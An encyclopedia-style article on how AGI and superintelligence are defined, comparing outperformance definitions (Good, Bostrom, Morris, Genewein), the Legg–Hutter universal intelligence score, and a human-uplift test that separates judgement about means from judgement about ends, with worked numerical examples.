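# Artificial superintelligence and general intelligence: the dispute over defining superintelligence by better direction and judgement than humans have

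## What general intelligence and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about the level of a typical person across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and learning an unfamiliar job. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI far beyond human ability across nearly all of them. Researchers and companies disagree about what "far beyond" requires. Some say a machine qualifies once it beats the best people at their own tasks. Others say it must also choose what is worth doing, and weigh the results, so well that people can no longer improve on its choices.

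Both terms contrast with narrow AI, which does one kind of thing. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts the shapes of proteins better than humans can but does nothing else. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Musser distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, which people often confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, could handle many kinds of task but were barely articulate.

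People disagree about whether any AGI exists yet. The most debated candidate in autumn 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All examples of superintelligence are hypothetical. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes an imagined system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

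### Why AGI has no agreed definition

The term "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice, with different meanings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind systems that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book's definition instead stressed self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built.

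Later definitions remain divided. OpenAI officially defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out economic value and requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

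The vagueness of the term "AGI" did little harm while AGI was far off. In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, compared AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which is easy enough to point towards from a distance. She argued that by 2026 the best systems were inside the cloud, having met some people's definitions while falling well short of others', so the term was no longer useful for describing how far AI had progressed.

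The events of September 2026 bear her out. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). He left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said without qualification that AGI had arrived. His post on X also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train the model (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

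The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web, in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), agreed about Huang but reported that Brockman was using an OpenAI definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Brockman's remarks fit the AGI Society's reading better. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" for which people have their own definitions. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler noted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

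Huang had given inconsistent definitions of AGI on other occasions. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, as Roytburg (2026) recalled in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Fox Business attributes to Huang and Nvidia the standard of top-tier scores on professional exams across a range of fields, which a system could meet without being able to create a company.

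The economist Basil Halperin looked at the same model and disagreed with Huang, telling Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, had concluded years before Huang that AGI had arrived. He holds that it came with the first language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He and Halperin could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about what counts as AGI.

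### Better than whom, at what, and with what help

The term "superintelligence" has the same problem, because it means intelligence beyond a level that has no settled definition. Anyone who defines it has to specify whom the machine must be better than, at what, and how much help each side may have.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ so much at any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level to exceed. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report what share of them it beats. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at roughly the median person but measure superintelligence against large groups of experts. Sources disagree about how to classify systems between those two levels. Keep the Future Human reserves "full" AGI for a system at or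 above top expert level on essentially every cognitive task, a standard no human meets. Genewein and colleagues would place a system that matched experts in all areas, without exceeding them, between AGI and superintelligence.

Definitions also differ in which tasks they count. Hendrycks and colleagues count only cognitive abilities, and use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that humans are a sensible measure of generality. They would rather aim for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and fill in where people are incapable. That goal depends heavily on which tasks count as important, which someone has to decide.

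The help a model gets can change its score by a third or more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model. In ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that feeds the game to a model and passes on its moves), Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. In a harness that kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations, it scored 99.9%.

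A model can also get help from people. Halperin asked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This counts as a success for the model only if the definition allows human supervision.

Humans use tools too, so comparing them with machines depends on which tools each may use. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to take each test with the same tools. They concede that a system's measured intelligence then depends on its tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. To keep the human standard from shifting as technology improves, Genewein and colleagues limit their hypothetical experts to the tools of 2010. Otherwise, human groups allowed to use any technology they can invent could in principle match a superintelligence by first building one.

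### Direction and judgement

A list of tasks can leave out the decisions about what to work on and whether the result is good enough. Direction means choosing the goals, problems and priorities for the work. Judgement means weighing options and results when no rule or answer key settles the matter.

Brockman gave Stratechery an example of both. OpenAI was using a model to optimise the design of its own chip, with about a month left before a deadline. The engineers knew the model's changes were correct but had not read them. They could have spent the month understanding the changes, but they let the model look for further improvements instead. The model did the optimising, which has a checkable result. People set the goal and decided how to use the month, a choice with no checkable answer. Brockman thinks software engineers in general are moving into this role of providing "the vision, the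 judgment, the feedback".

The division isn't fixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that while Astra was researching a supply chain for chips, it brought up a part of the chain he had not thought to ask about. Astra provided a small part of the direction there, within a project whose purpose Altman had already chosen.

There are two kinds of judgement, and much of the dispute over superintelligence depends on the difference between them. A hospital manager whose board has told her to cut waiting times for hip operations can open the theatres in the evening, hire another surgeon, or send some patients to a clinic across town. Choosing among these is judgement about means, or how best to reach a goal that is already fixed. The choice may be very hard, and she may have to make it before the evidence is in, but six months later she can check whether the waiting list is shorter.

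Now suppose the money for the extra surgeon would have to come out of the whole hospital's budget, and the manager must decide whether shorter waits matter more than keeping costs down. This requires judgement about ends, which means deciding which goals are worth pursuing and how much of one to give up for another. Better forecasts would help her see the effects of each choice, but she would still have to decide how much a month of somebody's pain matters. In practice the two kinds of judgement overlap, because evening operations also take evenings away from nurses. A manager who treats them only as a scheduling problem has made a decision about ends without noticing.

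Direction can involve judgement about ends or about means. A laboratory uses judgement about ends when it picks a disease to cure, and judgement about means when it picks which protein to study first.

Existing measures of general intelligence are much better at testing how well a system pursues goals than how well it chooses them. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten faculties, including planning, problem solving and a system's ability to monitor its own thinking. They class alignment with human values as a "propensity", something a system tends to do rather than something it can do, and leave it for separate study. A system could therefore score highest in all ten faculties without being tested on its choice of goals.

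### The jagged profile

These distinctions matter more because AI has improved unevenly. AI systems are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so a machine may pass one human standard long before it passes the rest.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a long-superseded OpenAI model, on ten abilities drawn from human intelligence testing. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total score of 57% was a poor guide to its performance on any one ability. They warned that a system scoring 90% would still be badly impaired if the missing 10% were memory, rather like a person with amnesia.

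By late 2026 AI systems' best results are much higher, but their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line. These percentages give only a rough ranking of the tasks, and they don't show how people would score. ARC-AGI-3 does allow a comparison with people, because ARC Prize tested it on about 500 members of the public. Astra, using its provider's harness, needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Yet ARC Prize's *Results* for October 2026 include a smaller model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, that scored 89% on the first ARC benchmark and under 3% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games people can solve. In November OpenAI's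 GPT-6.2 reached 100%, so this gap has closed at the frontier.

An AI system's strength at one task is also a poor guide to its strength at related tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly failing to produce valid chess endgame positions. It writes code very well and had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but it did not change its approach. A person with those skills would probably have stopped after a few failures and written the check. People guess what a colleague can do from what they have seen the colleague do, and the paper argues that judging machines this way badly misleads them.

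This makes "beyond human" hard to apply. If superintelligence means being better than people at every task, a single weakness disqualifies a system that outperforms them at everything else. If it means being better at virtually every task, someone must decide which weaknesses don't count, and a weakness in choosing goals may be harder to excuse than one in chess. The weaknesses may also be in abilities that few tests measure. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, attention, social understanding and monitoring one's own thinking.

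Proposed definitions of superintelligence fall into three families. Outperformance definitions, like those of the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, count a system as superintelligent if it beats the best humans, or the best groups of humans, at virtually every task. Human-obsolescence definitions, a term from Genewein and colleagues, count a system as superintelligent if adding humans to it no longer improves its results. Control-based definitions count a system as superintelligent if it could defeat or escape the people and institutions responsible for governing it.

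## Superintelligence as outperforming the best humans at every task

The oldest outperformance definition dates from 1965, when I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the definition together with the argument Good built on it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

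Good's argument depends on only one of the many activities his definition covers, designing machines. A machine that excelled only at this might start an intelligence explosion without being ultraintelligent, and one that was bad at it could surpass everyone at law, chemistry and chess without starting an explosion. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, although he also thought people had the advantage in imagination.

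Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence more specifically in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". It could be a computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and are much worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

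The "general wisdom" on Bostrom's list plausibly includes judgement about which goals are worthwhile, so a machine that brilliantly pursued foolish goals might not qualify as superintelligent under the 1998 wording. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term more abstractly. In the wording quoted by AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't mention wisdom, and readers disagree about whether ethics is one of the domains.

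The book also distinguishes three ways of being better, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. In the guide's example, someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times as quickly, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Defining superintelligence as "better" than humans without mentioning time leaves it unclear whether speed alone is enough.

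### Levels, margins and a petition

Good and Bostrom gave no procedure for deciding whether a machine is superintelligent. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, came closer by grading AI systems against percentiles of human performance. A system is "Competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. It is "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms 100% of humans. They also sort systems into narrow and general. They class AlphaFold as Superhuman but narrow, and call a system that is both Superhuman and general an artificial superintelligence.

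The top grade is harder to test than the others. A tester can estimate the 90th percentile from a few hundred people, but no sample can show that a system outperforms everyone, because the best person may not be in it. Chess has rankings that identify the best player, but there is nothing comparable for running a hospital.

Morris and colleagues also don't specify how many tasks a general system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels of it.

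Good required a machine to "far surpass" people, whereas Morris and colleagues require only that it beat them. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes measuring the margin by comparing an AI agent with teams of experts on families of related tasks, under the same conditions and price limits. For each family, the tester divides the agent's average lead by the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved that average. A result of 2 or more counts as a win. A superintelligence must win in every family and meet further conditions, such as sustained self-improvement.

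This procedure can show that a lead is real even when the lead is small. Suppose an agent leads the experts by one point on average, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is one point, the result is 1, and the agent fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is half a point, the result is 2, and the agent passes with the same one-point lead. To capture "far surpass", a tester would also have to set a minimum lead.

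Small differences in wording matter more when a definition is part of a political demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the nonprofit released the statement on 22 October 2025. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

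The petition's demand does not define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announces the same campaign on the institute's website but defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A ban using Hardin's wording would cover a system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks, while a ban using the petition's wording would not. Because AI's abilities are uneven across tasks, systems could spend years above Hardin's threshold but below the petition's.

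### Google DeepMind's bar

Genewein and colleagues set the most demanding standard of the group. They compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work, about as much as a large corporation or an entire research field. A superintelligence would have to outperform the experts reliably on virtually all tasks, and perhaps do so ten times faster, which means finishing within a year.

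Genewein and colleagues' standard avoids Bostrom's problem with groups that cannot hold a conversation, because it counts the best result the group could achieve by any arrangement, including leaving the job to its most suitable member. The machine may be a group too, since one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies running in parallel. They mention the human-obsolescence test as an alternative but keep their own standard.

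Nobody can stage such a contest, so the nearest evidence comes from problems that a field has already tried and failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues mention two AI results of this kind from 2026. One is a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The other is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage. These results suggest that AI can already outperform a research field on some problems in mathematics, but they don't show how it would do on virtually all tasks.

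The table compares the definitions by whom a machine must beat, at what, and with what help on each side.

| Definition | Better than whom | At what | With what help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, by far | All intellectual activities | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains, by far | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | Not specified |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, by far | Virtually all domains of interest | Not specified |
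| Morris and colleagues | Every human, by any margin | Most tasks in a wide range of non-physical ones | Left open |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Teams of experts, by a statistically significant margin | Every family of tasks in the test | Same conditions and price limits for both sides |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | All humans, significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Not specified |
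| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Experts have ten years and 2010 technology; the machine has about a tenth of the time |

### The Legg–Hutter score

Almost all of these definitions allow a few exceptions, so they need a way to combine wins and losses into one verdict. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both also co-wrote the Google DeepMind report, proposed a mathematical answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

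An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. Legg and Hutter's score is

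$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's value in that environment, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect there. It lies between 0 and 1.
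- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests.

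A toy example with three environments shows how the sum works. Suppose a card game takes one bit to describe, a maze two bits and a market three bits, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Real environments would take far more.)

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's value | A's weighted value | Agent B's value | B's weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.6 | 0.300 |
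| Maze | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Market | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.113 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | | 0.64 |

B has the higher score, although A is much better at the card game. If A were the best human and B a machine, B would be more intelligent on Legg and Hutter's measure but would not meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to outperform the best humans at every task.

B's lead also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, because the length of the shortest description varies between languages. In a language where the maze and the market each took one more bit to describe, their weights would halve and A would lead by 0.53 to 0.47. The usual reply is that changing languages adds at most a fixed length to any description, because the description can include a translator. Genewein and colleagues accept this in theory but concede that the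 choice of language may matter in practice.

The score excludes narrow systems, as a definition of superintelligence should. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, would get a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that records which actions earned rewards would score higher.

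Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has, by definition, the highest possible score on the scale. Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence below it on the same continuum, so they accept approximate thresholds for both. They note that AIXI has the best weighted average reward across environments but doesn't collect the most reward in every one. A specialist could therefore beat AIXI at the specialist's own task, and a definition that required beating every rival in every environment would exclude AIXI. Outperformance definitions are less strict because they only require beating humans.

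Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. It still helps show what an outperformance definition measures. The environment supplies the reward, and an agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible, whatever the reward is for. This is particularly relevant to the dispute over direction and judgement.

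A hospital manager has to weigh waiting times against costs. One environment could reward shorter waits and another could reward lower spending. An agent could score well in both, but its scores would not show which goal mattered more. Which of two agents does better can also depend on how much later rewards matter, and Legg and Hutter build that preference into the environment's rewards. They consider one agent that earns 0.9 in every round, and another that earns 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores and 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900.

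An environment could let the agent propose goals and have a panel of people reward the proposals they like. The agent would then be choosing goals in a sense, but its score would depend on how well it satisfied the panel. The measure covers judgement about means very broadly, but it treats all ends as given.

### The case for the definition

Supporters of the outperformance definition can treat that limitation as an advantage. People who disagree about which diseases deserve research money can still agree on whether a drug works. Similarly, the definition lets them compare a machine with human experts one task at a time without first agreeing on what is worth doing. It also makes claims of superintelligence easy to refute. Morris and colleagues point out that a tester can disprove a claim of general intelligence by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

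Morris and colleagues define superintelligence by what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious or thinks like a human. They treat autonomy separately from capability. A highly capable system might act independently, or it might work as a consultant that acts only when asked. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow.

This neutrality is useful in arguments about risk. A system that surpassed everyone at finding security holes, persuading people and designing weapons would be dangerous whether its goals were wise or foolish. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that designs better machines, whatever its motives. If superintelligence had to be wise by definition, a very capable machine with terrible goals wouldn't count as one, and a ban on superintelligence might not cover it.

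Testing task by task works best where the result itself shows whether the machine did better. A chess program shows that it is better by winning, and a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. Other work needs a grader, and human graders may fail to recognise the best answers of a machine that is better than they are. Genewein and colleagues describe measuring general intelligence above human level with any finite set of tests as an unsolved problem. "General wisdom" is especially hard to test because people don't agree on who the wisest humans are.

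### A human standard that moves

Genewein and colleagues fix the experts' technology at 2010, which keeps the human standard from rising as people's tools improve. It also gives the machine an unfair advantage, because the machine has everything people have learned since 2010, while the experts have to discover it again. On a scientific question that researchers answered in 2015, the machine could win by repeating their answer.

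Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people compared with machines should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person whose car has modern driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative. A comparison with people in 2010 is of little use for that decision. It is more useful for tracking machines' progress, since scores from different years then refer to the same standard.

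The two comparisons could lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine. A system might easily outperform researchers with the tools their field had in 2010, but lose to today's researchers working with other AI systems. Anyone who claims that a machine has outperformed humanity therefore has to specify which people it was compared with and what tools they had.

### Specialists and generalists

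Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, reject generality as a goal because they argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them on fewer tasks. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. They expect an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist.

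Goldfeder and colleagues think people are specialists too, but rarely notice because they judge themselves by human standards. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet ordinary computer programs play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people never have enough of these, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

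Defining superintelligence as outperforming humans can still work even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about people. The definition requires a machine to beat humans at human tasks, which is easier if humans are as limited as the Carlsen example suggests. A general system might lose to specialised machines at chess, protein folding and laundry while still beating every person at all three. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might match a specialist by sending each task to a dedicated part of itself, and the definitions in the table don't exclude such a design.

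Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This is closer to an outperformance definition than the argument suggests. The main change is that the machine doesn't have to start out better than people, as long as it can become better.

Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Legg and Hutter for emphasising ability over this kind of adaptability, but the criticism is only partly fair. An agent enters each of Legg and Hutter's environments without knowing which one it is in, and its rewards count from the first move, so learning quickly raises its score. Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that strong performance in all computable environments is not a feasible goal. Their own definition leaves out direction, because they let others decide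 whether a task's importance depends on economic value, social agreement or something else.

### Power, and tasks with a ceiling

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have almost the same brains as people before modern technology, but they are far more powerful because of their knowledge, tools and institutions. A machine could therefore be cleverer than everyone without being able to do much, and people with good tools, including AI, could remain more powerful than the machine.

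The objection works against predictions that high test scores will lead directly to control of the world. It has less force against the definition itself, which concerns performance rather than power. Genewein and colleagues also deny that a superintelligence would be all-powerful. It would still have to wait for experiments that nobody can simulate, and building things would still take time, energy and materials. But a definition covering all "human activity" includes some tasks where performance is hard to separate from power. Running a company well takes money, staff and legal authority as well as good decisions, so a fair comparison would have to give the AI and the humans the same resources.

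Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that most tasks leave as much room above human level as chess does. They expect AI to do little or no better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Legg and Hutter's coin game is a simple example of a task where people can reach the best possible performance. If the two coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time, so no machine can do better than a person who uses it.

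No machine could "greatly exceed" people at a task they already perform almost as well as possible, so a strict definition would make superintelligence impossible. Defenders of the definition have to exclude such tasks or accept a draw on them. This hardly matters if the tasks are few and minor. But if they include politics, negotiation and long-range planning, a machine could meet the definition and still have little advantage in the decisions that matter most.

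Human performance is a poor guide to where the ceilings are, so they are hard to tell in advance. We can't work out from Carlsen's games how much better a computer can play. A machine that cannot produce a better result can still gain an advantage through speed, which Genewein and colleagues count in their definition. A contract drafted in an hour instead of a month is worth more even if the wording is no better. Speed helps less with predicting an election, because every forecaster has to wait for the same late polls.

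## Superintelligence as improving on human direction and judgement

A machine could beat any team of experts at every problem they give it, yet still get better results when people choose its problems and check its choices. It would meet an outperformance definition of superintelligence but not the human-obsolescence definition, because people would still be better at deciding what it should work on.

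Genewein and colleagues describe the test as an alternative to their own contest against tens of thousands of experts. A tester measures the system's general intelligence score when it works alone and again when it works with a large group of people. If the two scores are virtually the same, the system counts as superintelligent.

The test can find weaknesses that a contest between people and machines misses. Suppose a machine solves 90 of 100 problems and the best human team solves 40. If the team's 40 include five of the ten problems the machine missed, and correct answers are easy to recognise, the two together can solve 95. A contest compares only 90 with 40, but the test compares 90 with 95, so it reveals those five problems even if the tester doesn't know beforehand where the machine is weak. This is useful when AI's abilities are as uneven as they are now.

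The definition also needs no exception for tasks that people already do as well as possible, such as Legg and Hutter's coin game, where neither a machine nor a sensible person can improve on the other's guess.

### Measuring what people add

The test compares two values:

$$\text{uplift} = V(\text{AI with humans}) - V(\text{AI alone})$$

$V$ is the value of the results, on whatever scale suits the task. A positive uplift means people still improve the system's work. A system with an uplift of about zero on virtually everything would be superintelligent.

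*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, uses a related formula. It takes the team's score and subtracts the score of the human or the machine alone, whichever is higher. The two formulas agree when the machine is the stronger member, as any candidate for superintelligence would normally be, but differ when it is the weaker one. If a machine scores 20 alone, and people score 80 with or without it, the uplift is 60 even though the people do all the useful work, while the review's formula gives 0.

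Both formulas differ from the usual way to show that AI helps, which is to compare people who have AI with people who don't. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people did better on average with AI than without it. But people and AI together did not, on average, beat whichever of them was better alone.

People working with a machine may ignore its good advice or accept its bad advice, and their own useful knowledge then makes no difference. An experiment that finds no uplift from adding people may therefore have tested a badly organised team. A fair test has to use the best arrangement anyone can find, including one in which people leave the machine alone. Under that rule people can't lower the score, although their time still costs money. Researchers rarely make this comparison. Of the 84 sets of studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi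 reviewed, only seven examined how well people and machines complement each other, and none of those involved a language model.

A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence applies the same idea to whole industries by considering how far output would fall if all the people disappeared. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it can produce anything at all without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Farming has not reached adequacy, because without people the machines would stand idle and there would be no harvest. Yet giving up farm machinery would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, so machines can be essential to nearly all of an industry's output and still depend completely on human direction.

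Someone also has to decide how small an uplift from humans counts as none. The post's author treats AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. The author calls this threshold fairly arbitrary, and it is much looser than Genewein and colleagues' standard of "virtually identically".

Their version has a different weakness because a general score is an average. If a thousand tasks have equal weight, an uplift of 15 points on one of them raises the average by only 0.015 points. A system could therefore pass while people were still improving the few decisions that mattered most. Checking the uplift separately in each important field would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which fields are important.

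### Three invented cases

The table applies the formula to three tasks, with invented scores out of 100.

| Task | AI with humans | AI alone | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that someone has already chosen | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Choosing a research programme | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Dividing a city budget between parks and roads | No score yet | No score yet | Unknown |

For the theorem, the score is the percentage chance of a correct proof within a month. A computer can check the proof. The system has passed mathematicians at this task, since their help doesn't improve the odds.

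The research programme belongs to a charity that wants to reduce malaria deaths. The programme's score is the reduction in deaths after ten years, as a percentage of the largest possible reduction. Left alone, the system favours questions it can answer quickly. When experienced researchers steer it towards slower work that leads to treatments, the score is 15 percentage points higher. The system has not surpassed them at this task, however well it carries out each experiment.

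OpenAI's research milestones distinguish between these kinds of work. Fortune (2026) reported that in September the company said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction". Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that can set its own questions with less human input. A system could reach that milestone and still have a large uplift if it chose worse questions than people would.

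Choosing the research programme takes a lot of judgement, but only about means, because the charity had already decided to measure success by deaths from malaria. The city has not decided how much parks matter relative to roads. Suppose the system alone produces a budget that scores 40 for parks and 90 for roads, while the system and the city's officials together produce one that scores 80 for parks and 60 for roads. Which budget is better depends on how much weight each goal gets.

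| Weight on parks | Weight on roads | AI with humans | AI alone | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 66 | 75 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 72 | 60 | 12 |

The officials improve the budget if parks have a weight above about 0.43, and make it worse if the weight is lower. (Officials who had agreed to a weight of 0.3 would have accepted the system's budget, so the uplift would be zero.) The machine and the two budgets are the same in every row. Someone has to choose the weights, which are a judgement about ends, before $V$ has a value. The uplift test therefore measures how well a system pursues ends, including how well it chooses problems that serve them, but takes the ends themselves as given.

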